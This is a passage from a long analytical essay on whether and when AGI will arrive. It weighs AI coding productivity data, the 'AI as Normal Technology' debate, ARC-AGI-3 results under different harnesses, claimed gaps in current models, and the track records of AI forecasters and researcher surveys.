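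Nobody assigned these tools at random, so some developers may have adopted them just as they were about to get busier. The researchers checked for this in several ways, including running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. A more basic problem is that releases vary in size, so a 30% rise understates the gain if developers now put more into each one. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

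The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in two, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps aren't much good or people haven't found them yet.

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. In 2024 it linked AI use to slower delivery and less stable software. By 2025, TechTarget reports, AI use was still linked to instability but no longer to slower delivery. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the continued instability was no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second". DORA expects many organisations to become less productive at first, while people learn the tools, check more code and expand their testing, according to @IT's summary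 of its 2026 report on returns from AI.

Averages can also hide large differences between teams. CircleCI (2026), which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, compared September 2025 with a year earlier. The average number of runs per project rose by 59%, but the median team's rose by only 4%. The top 5% of teams nearly doubled theirs. A team can run more tests without finishing more software, and CircleCI profits when customers run more, but neither fact can explain why the gains were so concentrated.

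### When agents also test, review and plan

Amdahl's law is an argument against large gains only while AI is confined to one part of the job. In the earlier example, 60 minutes of the job weren't coding. Suppose half of that time goes to testing and review and half to planning. If agents make testing and review three times as fast, the job takes 8 + 10 + 30 = 48 minutes, and the speed-up rises from 1.5 to 2.1. If they also halve the planning time, the job takes 33 minutes, and the speed-up rises to 3. Each further task that agents take over adds more to the speed-up than the last, because less of the other work remains.

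Claude already reviews most of Anthropic's code changes before a person looks at them, and Sumner's translation of Bun relied on models to find faults in each other's work. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI isn't yet good at, and better models could remove those. Deciding what a program should do is harder to hand over to AI, and agents that misread a request may approve each other's mistakes.

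Trials of autocomplete are therefore weak evidence about agents that handle most of a project, and sceptics can't assume the figure of 1.5 will always apply. But anyone who claims rapid gains has to show that agents are reliably taking over the other stages, and a rising share of AI-written code doesn't show that.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extend this reasoning from software to the whole economy. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, is the best-known alternative to forecasts of sudden transformation. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that will escape human control.

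Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the spread of a technology into four stages that move at different speeds. The first is a new ability, such as a language model. Next comes a product built on it, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then use the product, for instance to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and institutions change how they work to take advantage of it. A new model can arrive every few months, but a hospital can't rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for errors that quickly. Narayanan told Persuasion that he expects these changes to take decades, though he also said, "we're not AI skeptics".

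AGI therefore matters less than both sides suppose. In a follow-up essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, because large economic effects do not suddenly appear at any level of ability. If so, whether Astra counts as AGI would make little practical difference, and the arrival of AGI would not immediately reduce the work businesses have to do.

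When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, many of them became newly interested in the essay. This displeased Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a single product release should hardly change anyone's view of where AI is going. By the same reasoning, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis need not change their view, since it was an advance in ability and their argument concerns what happens after such advances. Their position is consistent, but it also means that no benchmark result could count against their argument.

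Narayanan and Kapoor published their main update, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, in June 2026. They divide a programmer's job into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI has reduced the work of executing, but that people still need a deep understanding of the system to decide what to build, check the result and answer for it.

They found that companies often blamed AI for layoffs with other causes. Snap, which cut about 1,000 jobs and said that AI wrote 65% of its new code, was under pressure from an activist investor to reduce costs. New York began asking companies to disclose whether AI had contributed to mass layoffs, and by late May 2026 only one had ticked the box, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, though companies may have reasons not to tick it. Better evidence comes from Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of software engineers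 was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9% fewer jobs, which is not negligible but falls short of mass replacement.

The essay is more persuasive about the present than about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor say that when AI can take over a decision, people move on to harder ones, and that this can continue without limit. But under the stricter definitions of AGI, an AI would match people at the harder decisions too. People might still keep the job because laws and customers required someone to be held responsible, and Narayanan and Kapoor want society to insist on that. This is a good reason to expect human engineers to stay in charge of important systems, but it depends on people's choices rather than on limits to what AI can do.

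### AI that helps to spread AI

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that benchmarks can mislead, that AI can do more than it can do reliably, and that safety-critical fields adopt new tools slowly. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate how different AI may be, since no earlier technology could have changed so much about what it means to be human. Others dislike the word "normal" for the opposite reason, including Watters (2026), whose talk to educators, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats it as a rhetorical choice that people should reject.

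A more specific objection is that AI may speed up its own adoption. An agent can connect itself to a company's old software, write the training material and answer the staff's questions, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. New firms built around agents could also take customers from established firms that adopt them too slowly. The long delays in adopting earlier technologies would then be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

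This would remove only some delays. An agent can draft a new hospital procedure in an afternoon, but it can't make the regulator approve it or the doctors trust it. New firms also need customers to notice them. In app marketplaces, an early test of this, AI made apps much cheaper to launch, but customers used new apps no more than before. So far the objection describes a possibility, and there is little evidence of it outside technology companies.

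### Business use and profits in 2026

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is rising gradually, and it is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures count businesses rather than workers or sales, so a hairdresser counts as much as a bank in them. They also don't distinguish a firm that relies on AI agents from one that occasionally uses AI to draft an email.

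AI's effect on profits has been slower to appear. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect on their operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, even though models had improved greatly in that time. The effect could have grown at companies that already had one, and competition may pass some of the benefit to customers. Still, if better models quickly raised profits, more companies should have begun to report an effect.

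*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports a large experiment that Microsoft ran with firms in many industries. Microsoft's AI assistant helped office workers finish some core tasks in less time, and they also created slightly more documents. The researchers suspect that AI makes meetings more effective too, but that workers are as likely to move more work into meetings as to hold fewer of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued, in a passage quoted by Fortune, that productivity gains from any technology require training, further investment and changes to how an organisation works.

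These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the last few years better than predictions that AI would have transformed most businesses by now. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026), writing that people are taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

The figures are a much weaker test of the forecasts that worry METR and the AI Futures Project. In those forecasts, AI first speeds up research at a handful of labs, where most of the usual delays are short. The people who build a model can use it the same day, already understand it, and don't need a regulator's approval to run an experiment. Labs could therefore progress very fast even if hairdressers and banks adopted AI slowly. Slow adoption would delay the effects on everyone else, unless the new AI was good enough to overcome the delays that held up earlier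 systems.

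## Whether current models lack something essential

Some sceptics think that more training of the present kind will never make AI agents reliable, because the models lack an ability that people have. They disagree about which one, but the usual candidates are learning on the job, learning from little data, understanding how the world works, and having goals or ideas of one's own. If a few more rounds of training would fix today's agents, their unreliability is only weak evidence against imminent AGI. But if AGI needs an invention that nobody has made yet, extending METR's trend line can't predict when AGI will arrive.

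These claims are hard to settle unless their proponents say beforehand what would count against them. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, did that in 2026 and got his answer within months.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a model's release. Language models mostly can't do it, because the developer stops adjusting the network's numbers once training ends. What a user tells the model goes into its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time, and is lost after the session unless other software saves it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares using today's AI to "working with a brilliant and extremely well-educated recruit" for whom it is "always their first day at the job", as quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

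Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint to Patel in October 2025. He said that agents didn't remember what people told them, and he expected fixing this and their other shortcomings to take about a decade. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025 but basically did after it. Agents still lacked continual learning, so a good deal of programming evidently doesn't need it.

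Cruder methods may be able to stand in for it. A longer context window lets an agent reread everything relevant. In one of OpenAI's tests, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 96.3% in conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Written notes also help. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to summarise its work whenever the window filled up, and each summary could leave out why an earlier fix had failed. With Astra, it can keep notes from one window to the next and search the old windows for anything it didn't write down. Labs can also retrain models often. ARC Prize's *Results* lists five OpenAI releases between 9 July and 17 November 2026.

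Retraining doesn't help a company whose way of working isn't in any training data. Notes do help, but they store statements, and much of what an employee learns in a year is closer to a skill, such as knowing which warnings are safe to ignore. Some researchers therefore want networks that keep changing after release. Jack Clark quotes the start-up Noeri in his newsletter. Noeri complains that most AI is "trained once and then frozen" and is working on models that learn while people use them.

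The sceptics' case would be much weaker if an agent with six months of notes on a project clearly outperformed a fresh copy of the same model that had only the project's documents, and if the agent kept improving about as fast as a new employee. I know of no such comparison so far. Results from 2026 show much better memory over hours but provide almost no evidence about months.

### Learning from little data

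Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. By this standard, a program that needs millions of games to master chess hasn't shown much intelligence, however well it plays. Chollet used to regard language models as a dead end. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his old podcast remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI "by five to 10 years". Bach's complaint that models have to be trained on the internet is also about efficiency.

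Children need far fewer words than large language models do, but they take in a great deal of data through their eyes. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model.

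Another, more practical reply to Bach is that a lab pays for the inefficient training once and can then copy the model for millions of users. The inefficiency does more harm where there is little to learn from, as with a program that only one company uses. Chollet's latest test measures how quickly the finished model learns something new, which is what matters in such cases.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

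ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a player into a simple two-dimensional game without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win. People with no preparation solved all 135 games.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula for each level is

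score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as that person scores 1%. Thinking between actions is free, and later levels count for more.

This is a demanding scale for people too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A person who completed every game but took 44% more actions than the reference player on every level would get that score.

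In March, the best frontier model scored 0.37%. Soon afterwards, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this scandalously bad for a model working on famous mathematical problems, but scandalously good compared with its predecessor's 0.43%. Extrapolating from that improvement, he expected models to reach the top of the scale by the end of the year.

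### Why Astra has two scores

OpenAI studied Sol's games and attributed much of its confusion to the harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

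OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and it summarised old messages (compaction) instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. Chollet accepted these settings as fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he allows general settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark.

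When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on games that it keeps largely private. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The "provider adapter" keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
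| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised is therefore ARC Prize's measurement too. It shows that Astra, with the kind of memory OpenAI's customers get, can learn almost any game of this sort efficiently. The 62.7% shows how well Astra does when it has to decide for itself what to write down, in a setup used for every company's models. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

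The Next Web's title *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, since the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. But OpenAI's launch table does exaggerate the improvement by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when only Sol's score used the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI models. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost at least $139 a game, since the test can't have included more than 135 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each game they completed.

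Other companies soon caught up. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

These results refute the claim that language models can't learn an unfamiliar task from as little experience as a person needs. They don't refute Bach's broader complaint, because Astra brought everything it had learned from its enormous training to each game. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

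### Understanding the world

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks fail on inputs too unlike their training data. He wants AI to have symbolic world models, which are explicit records of objects and rules that a program can update and reason with. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 look much like such records. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying (nothing), and which way the player is facing.

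Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating but said the key question was how robust the ability is. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works. This matters because if Astra learned to write such notes in ordinary training, Marcus was right about what AI needs but wrong to doubt that language models could acquire it. ARC Prize has seen similar, less precise notes from other models, which makes it more likely that Astra learned the ability this way.

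LeCun argues that text contains too little information for a machine to learn about the physical world from it, and that an intelligent machine has to predict the results of its actions and plan with those predictions. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell gives an example in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026). Robots can already load a dishwasher, but a more general system would notice if a dog came over and licked the dishes, and would rinse them again. A chatbot could probably give the right answer if somebody described the dog to it, but the robot has to notice that the dog matters without being told.

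If a language model that had learned mostly from text could control a robot and handle such surprises in kitchens it had never seen, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against it, because Astra had to predict the effects of its actions and use those predictions to plan. But the games have only a few kinds of object and no chance events, so they are far simpler than a kitchen.

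### Goals and original ideas

*Money for nothing* (Buck, 2026), a column written with the help of Claude, contrasts Astra with a toddler who chooses its own goal, escaping from a high chair when the vegetables arrive. Buck argues that a mind that can't want or refuse anything is "general labour", not general intelligence.

Astra does refuse some requests, such as writing certain attacks on software, but only because OpenAI trained it to. The toddler's dislike of vegetables presumably comes partly from evolution, so the origin of a goal can't be the whole difference. A model that kept pursuing aims nobody had given it would meet Buck's objection, but it would also alarm its developers. None of the common definitions of AGI requires such aims. ARC-AGI-3 tests the weaker ability to discover a goal that the designer has already set.

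In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), the economist Ajay Agrawal says that machines excel at prediction but only people can weigh values and trade-offs. He was discussing business, not AGI. A model can already compare options against preferences that somebody gives it, so part of the remaining question is who has the right to decide. It would count against Agrawal's claim if people who let a model make such choices were as satisfied afterwards as when they chose for themselves.

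Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is harder to test. Astra has produced new mathematics. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and later lowered that number to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. But people posed that problem, as they did the famous conjectures that AI proved later in the year. Better evidence of originality would be a concept or question that an AI proposed first and mathematicians took up in their own work.

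### Jagged abilities

Researchers call AI's abilities jagged because models do very well at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. According to R&D World, Karpathy has observed that the best language models can solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with "some very dumb problems".

Proofs are hard for people partly because they are long and need a lot of specialised knowledge, but length and specialised knowledge are not much of an obstacle for a model. Marcus, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, adds that a computer can check mathematics and generate unlimited practice problems with correct answers, which no one can do for military strategy. He accuses people who infer AGI from mathematical success of the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

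OpenAI's launch figures illustrate his point. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. Despite its large gain on ARC-AGI-3, it scored 61.2 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, barely above Sol's 60.9. Scores from different tests aren't directly comparable, but such uneven gains suggest that progress in one ability is a poor guide to progress in others.

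Some of the unevenness in models' abilities comes from the software around them. Sol did badly at simple games partly because it couldn't retain its plans, and changing two settings fixed much of the problem. A failure that looks like a missing ability may therefore be an ordinary engineering fault, so lists of silly mistakes need careful interpretation.

Greg Brockman thinks AGI will still be jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than others. Some months before Astra's release, he put OpenAI at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, which he predicted could handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. In his view, the unevenness doesn't matter if the model does well enough at its worst tasks.

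Marcus doubts that the floor will rise that way, because he thinks the silly failures come from how language models work. He argues that the mind has many parts that work differently, and predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the whole idea of AI catching up with people. They say there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing.

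Brockman's definition is reasonable, but it is harder to meet than it seems. Suppose a model is good enough at 95% of all kinds of computer task, and each job involves 20 kinds chosen at random. The chance that the model can do all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of jobs, a person would still have to help with at least one kind of task.

A fair test of the floor would use simple tasks that outsiders invent after a model's release, so nobody could have trained the model for them. Marcus also made a bet on ten tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. When Astra came out, Marcus believed no AI had succeeded at any of them.

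### When an agent forgets a project's conventions

Developers run into several of these gaps at once in their daily work. Suppose a team formats every date with one shared function. An agent writes its own function instead and corrects this when a developer points it out, but then makes the same mistake in a new session.

The usual remedy is a file of instructions that the harness gives to the agent at the start of every session. This works well for rules that fit in a sentence, but less well when the file has grown to 200 rules, or when nobody has written down that the team avoids a certain design because of an outage three years ago. A good new colleague would pick up many conventions from the surrounding code without being told.

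Agents can do that too, but they may need a reminder. When OpenAI tested Astra on FrontierCode, a benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code, it added a message like the one Codex uses, telling Astra to inspect nearby code, reuse existing functions and "Follow established conventions." With that message, Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of tasks.

Better notes and longer context windows should make such reminders rarer, possibly without any new invention. So a developer can be tired of repeating the same correction and still have no firm view on whether AGI needs a breakthrough.

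## How past forecasts have fared, and who is placed to judge

Arguments about what AI still can't do haven't settled when AGI will arrive, so forecasters' track records are also relevant. People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed.

A forecast can get the date wrong, as when a computer chess champion expected in ten years takes 39, or the direction wrong, as when somebody announces that progress is ending just before it speeds up. Optimists about AI have mostly been wrong about dates, while several well-known sceptics have been wrong about direction. That doesn't necessarily make the optimists better guides, because a date that is off by 40 years is no use for planning.

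### Deadlines that have passed

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the chess forecast in 1958, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing "any work a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists both forecasts, along with Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000 and the roboticist Hans Moravec's expectation of computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010.

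The website shows that eminent researchers have been wrong by decades, but it collects only failures, so it can't show how often forecasters are right. Simon was also wrong about the approach, because the hand-written symbolic programs of the time stalled well before they could do most human work. People who extrapolate from METR's chart have measurements that Simon lacked, but they too assume that the present approach will keep working.

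In 2024 Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any person within two years. In March 2026, shortly before that deadline, the best frontier model was still far worse than people at ARC-AGI-3. Musk was therefore wrong about general ability, but less wrong about mathematics, where AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis by November.

### Amodei's 90 per cent

Amodei's best-known forecast is easier to grade because it had a number and a deadline. In March 2025 he said that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't make clear whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all the code that anyone produced.

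On that reading the forecast failed, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded once the six months were up. The Information asked Anthropic's Claude to grade Amodei, and it gave him an F. About a month later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) considered the more charitable reading, that Amodei had meant only Anthropic, and doubted that even this had come true.

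Amodei's forecast did come true at Anthropic, but the date depends on the measure. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported the company's claim in January. Yet Anthropic later reported only "more than 80%" for the code it merged in May, and its prospectus gives more than 90% of contributions for September. The forecast therefore took between 10 and 18 months to come true, compared with the six months at most that Amodei had predicted.

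It is unclear whether the forecast has come true for the world's code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits the quotation, which the site had saved for a year expecting to laugh at it, and concludes that AI might well have written 90% of the lines produced in March 2026. JetBrains' average of 47% a few months later doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it counts every developer equally. The heaviest users of agents probably produce the most lines, so AI's share of all lines could be much higher than its share of a typical developer's.

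Anthropic has predicted AI that roughly matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this to be clearly false by the middle of that year, but adds that it could take longer to tell if Anthropic doesn't release its best models. The paper's own, more modest forecast was that AI would by then succeed more often than not at research engineering tasks that take a skilled person a full day. METR's 16-hour estimate suggests that this came true early, but OpenAI's records of its own research suggest that it still hadn't by October.

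The other forecast is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* rated that prediction as still undecided. It rated him wrong on his prediction that secret methods would give American labs a lasting lead, because the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind.

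### Predictions of a stall

Sceptics are harder to grade because they give dates less often, and a forecast of "not soon" takes a long time to check. In 2006 the organisers of a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Those answers may turn out to be as wrong as Simon's forecast, but the 50 years don't end until 2056.

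Some sceptical claims have been specific enough to test. In January 2022 LeCun told Fridman that no model trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains it. By spring 2023 chatbots could correctly answer what happens to the object. LeCun can fairly reply that answering in words is different from dealing with a real table, but his claim was about what a model could learn from text.

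Two months after LeCun's remark, Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". GPT-4 came out a year later, and Marcus was wrong to suggest a wall. But he also wrote that neural networks were unreliable and made things up. He was right about that, and developers still complain about it.

People who expected a slowdown in 2025 had a better reason, because pretraining had slowed down. Kokotajlo, who was one of them, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and said that events like "the pretraining slowdown" had probably shaped his intuitions. But time horizons kept growing because reinforcement learning took over from pretraining, and the labs found this way round the slowdown faster than the doubters had expected.

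Others misjudged progress on particular tests. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and the forecasting crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU, benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. More recently, the speed of progress on ARC-AGI-3 surprised Chollet.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* changed their minds

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a future in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were later. Many readers nonetheless took the scenario as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027.

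The mode and median of a forecast can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists what two of the authors believed at different times. The last row of the table applies a revision from the following April, which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

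| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

They define AGI strictly, as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026 the *Guardian* and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his date back. His median had moved back by about two and a half years, but the reports exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with new medians.

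AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the group moved its forecast earlier again in April. METR had improved its task set, new models had stayed on the fast trend, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought an AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years before a lab would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. He lowered that requirement to one year.

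The August update brought the dates only slightly closer. It added two new methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue, and both gave nearly the same date for automated coding as METR's time horizons. AI Futures Project found this encouraging but admitted that subconscious bias might have affected its choice of inputs. After METR's visit to Anthropic, the whole group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By late November, Kokotajlo told Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to become fully automated that year.

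The authors deserve credit for publishing their revisions, which makes them easy to check. The revisions also show how much a few months of evidence can change such forecasts. In about a year and a half, Kokotajlo moved his dates years later, then most of the way back. Anyone who plans around his most recent dates should expect another revision of similar size.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that, by the end of 2025, progress on its quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Other ways of averaging the same predictions gave up to 84%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

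If that pace continued, the takeoff expected in January 2027 would start in late 2027, about 32 months after publication instead of 21 (21 divided by 0.65). The superintelligence expected at the end of 2027 would arrive in the middle of 2029. By August 2026 the estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. The authors did this grading themselves and concede some plain misses, including the prediction that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

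Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote a rougher scenario in 2021 that, according to him and Lifland, anticipated the rise of chatbots, limits on AI chip exports and $100 million training runs. That is an impressive record for a forecast made before ChatGPT, although it covers only developments leading up to AGI.

### Who has forecast best lately

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, had 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their answers with the results:

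| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

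The respondents were not typical. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by nearly half. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, perhaps because they think about it so much themselves.

People who expected AGI by 2030 forecast the coming year about as well as those who expected it later. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. So we can't tell who is right about AGI from the accuracy of their one-year forecasts. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree by 20 years about AGI, because only one of them thinks high scores lead to it.

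Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected it to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies expected it to be slightly faster than it was, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits that rule.

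Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result suits him, although he judges his own predictions to have been too slow. A bigger problem is that the scorecard covers 18 months of very rapid progress, when those who expected the most were likely to do well. The optimists would have come last on a scorecard for 1965 to 1985.

### What AI researchers expect

Forecasters are a small, self-selected group, so surveys of AI researchers are a useful check. But small changes in the question can shift the answer by decades. The table gives the year by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance.

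| Survey | What respondents had to date | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, 170 respondents | AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2022, AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
| 2023, 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
| 2022, AI researchers | Full automation of every occupation | 2164 |
| 2023, AI researchers | The same | 2116 |

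*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) is the oldest of these surveys. Its questions about "most professions" and "a typical human" set a much lower bar than the 2023 survey's "every task", so the later median in 2023 doesn't show that researchers had become more cautious. The sample also mattered. Of the people who had attended conferences on AGI, 65% replied, compared with 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses and had a median of 2040, while the medians of the other three groups fell between 2048 and 2050.

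Wording had an even larger effect in the 2023 survey. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. Yet the median forecast for occupations was 69 years later than for tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, suggest that full automation also needs economic deployment. But the researchers surveyed were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A likelier explanation is that "every occupation" brings surgeons and priests to mind, while "every task" sounds abstract.

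Even with the same definition, answers depend on the form of the question. Researchers can name the year in which the chance reaches 50%, or give the chance by a fixed year, such as 20 years from now. Asking about a fixed year tends to produce later timelines. Sarma and colleagues put such effects at 10 to 15 years, about as large as the 13-year shift from 2060 to 2047. The shift is still informative because the two surveys used the same wording, but 2047 is not a precise estimate.

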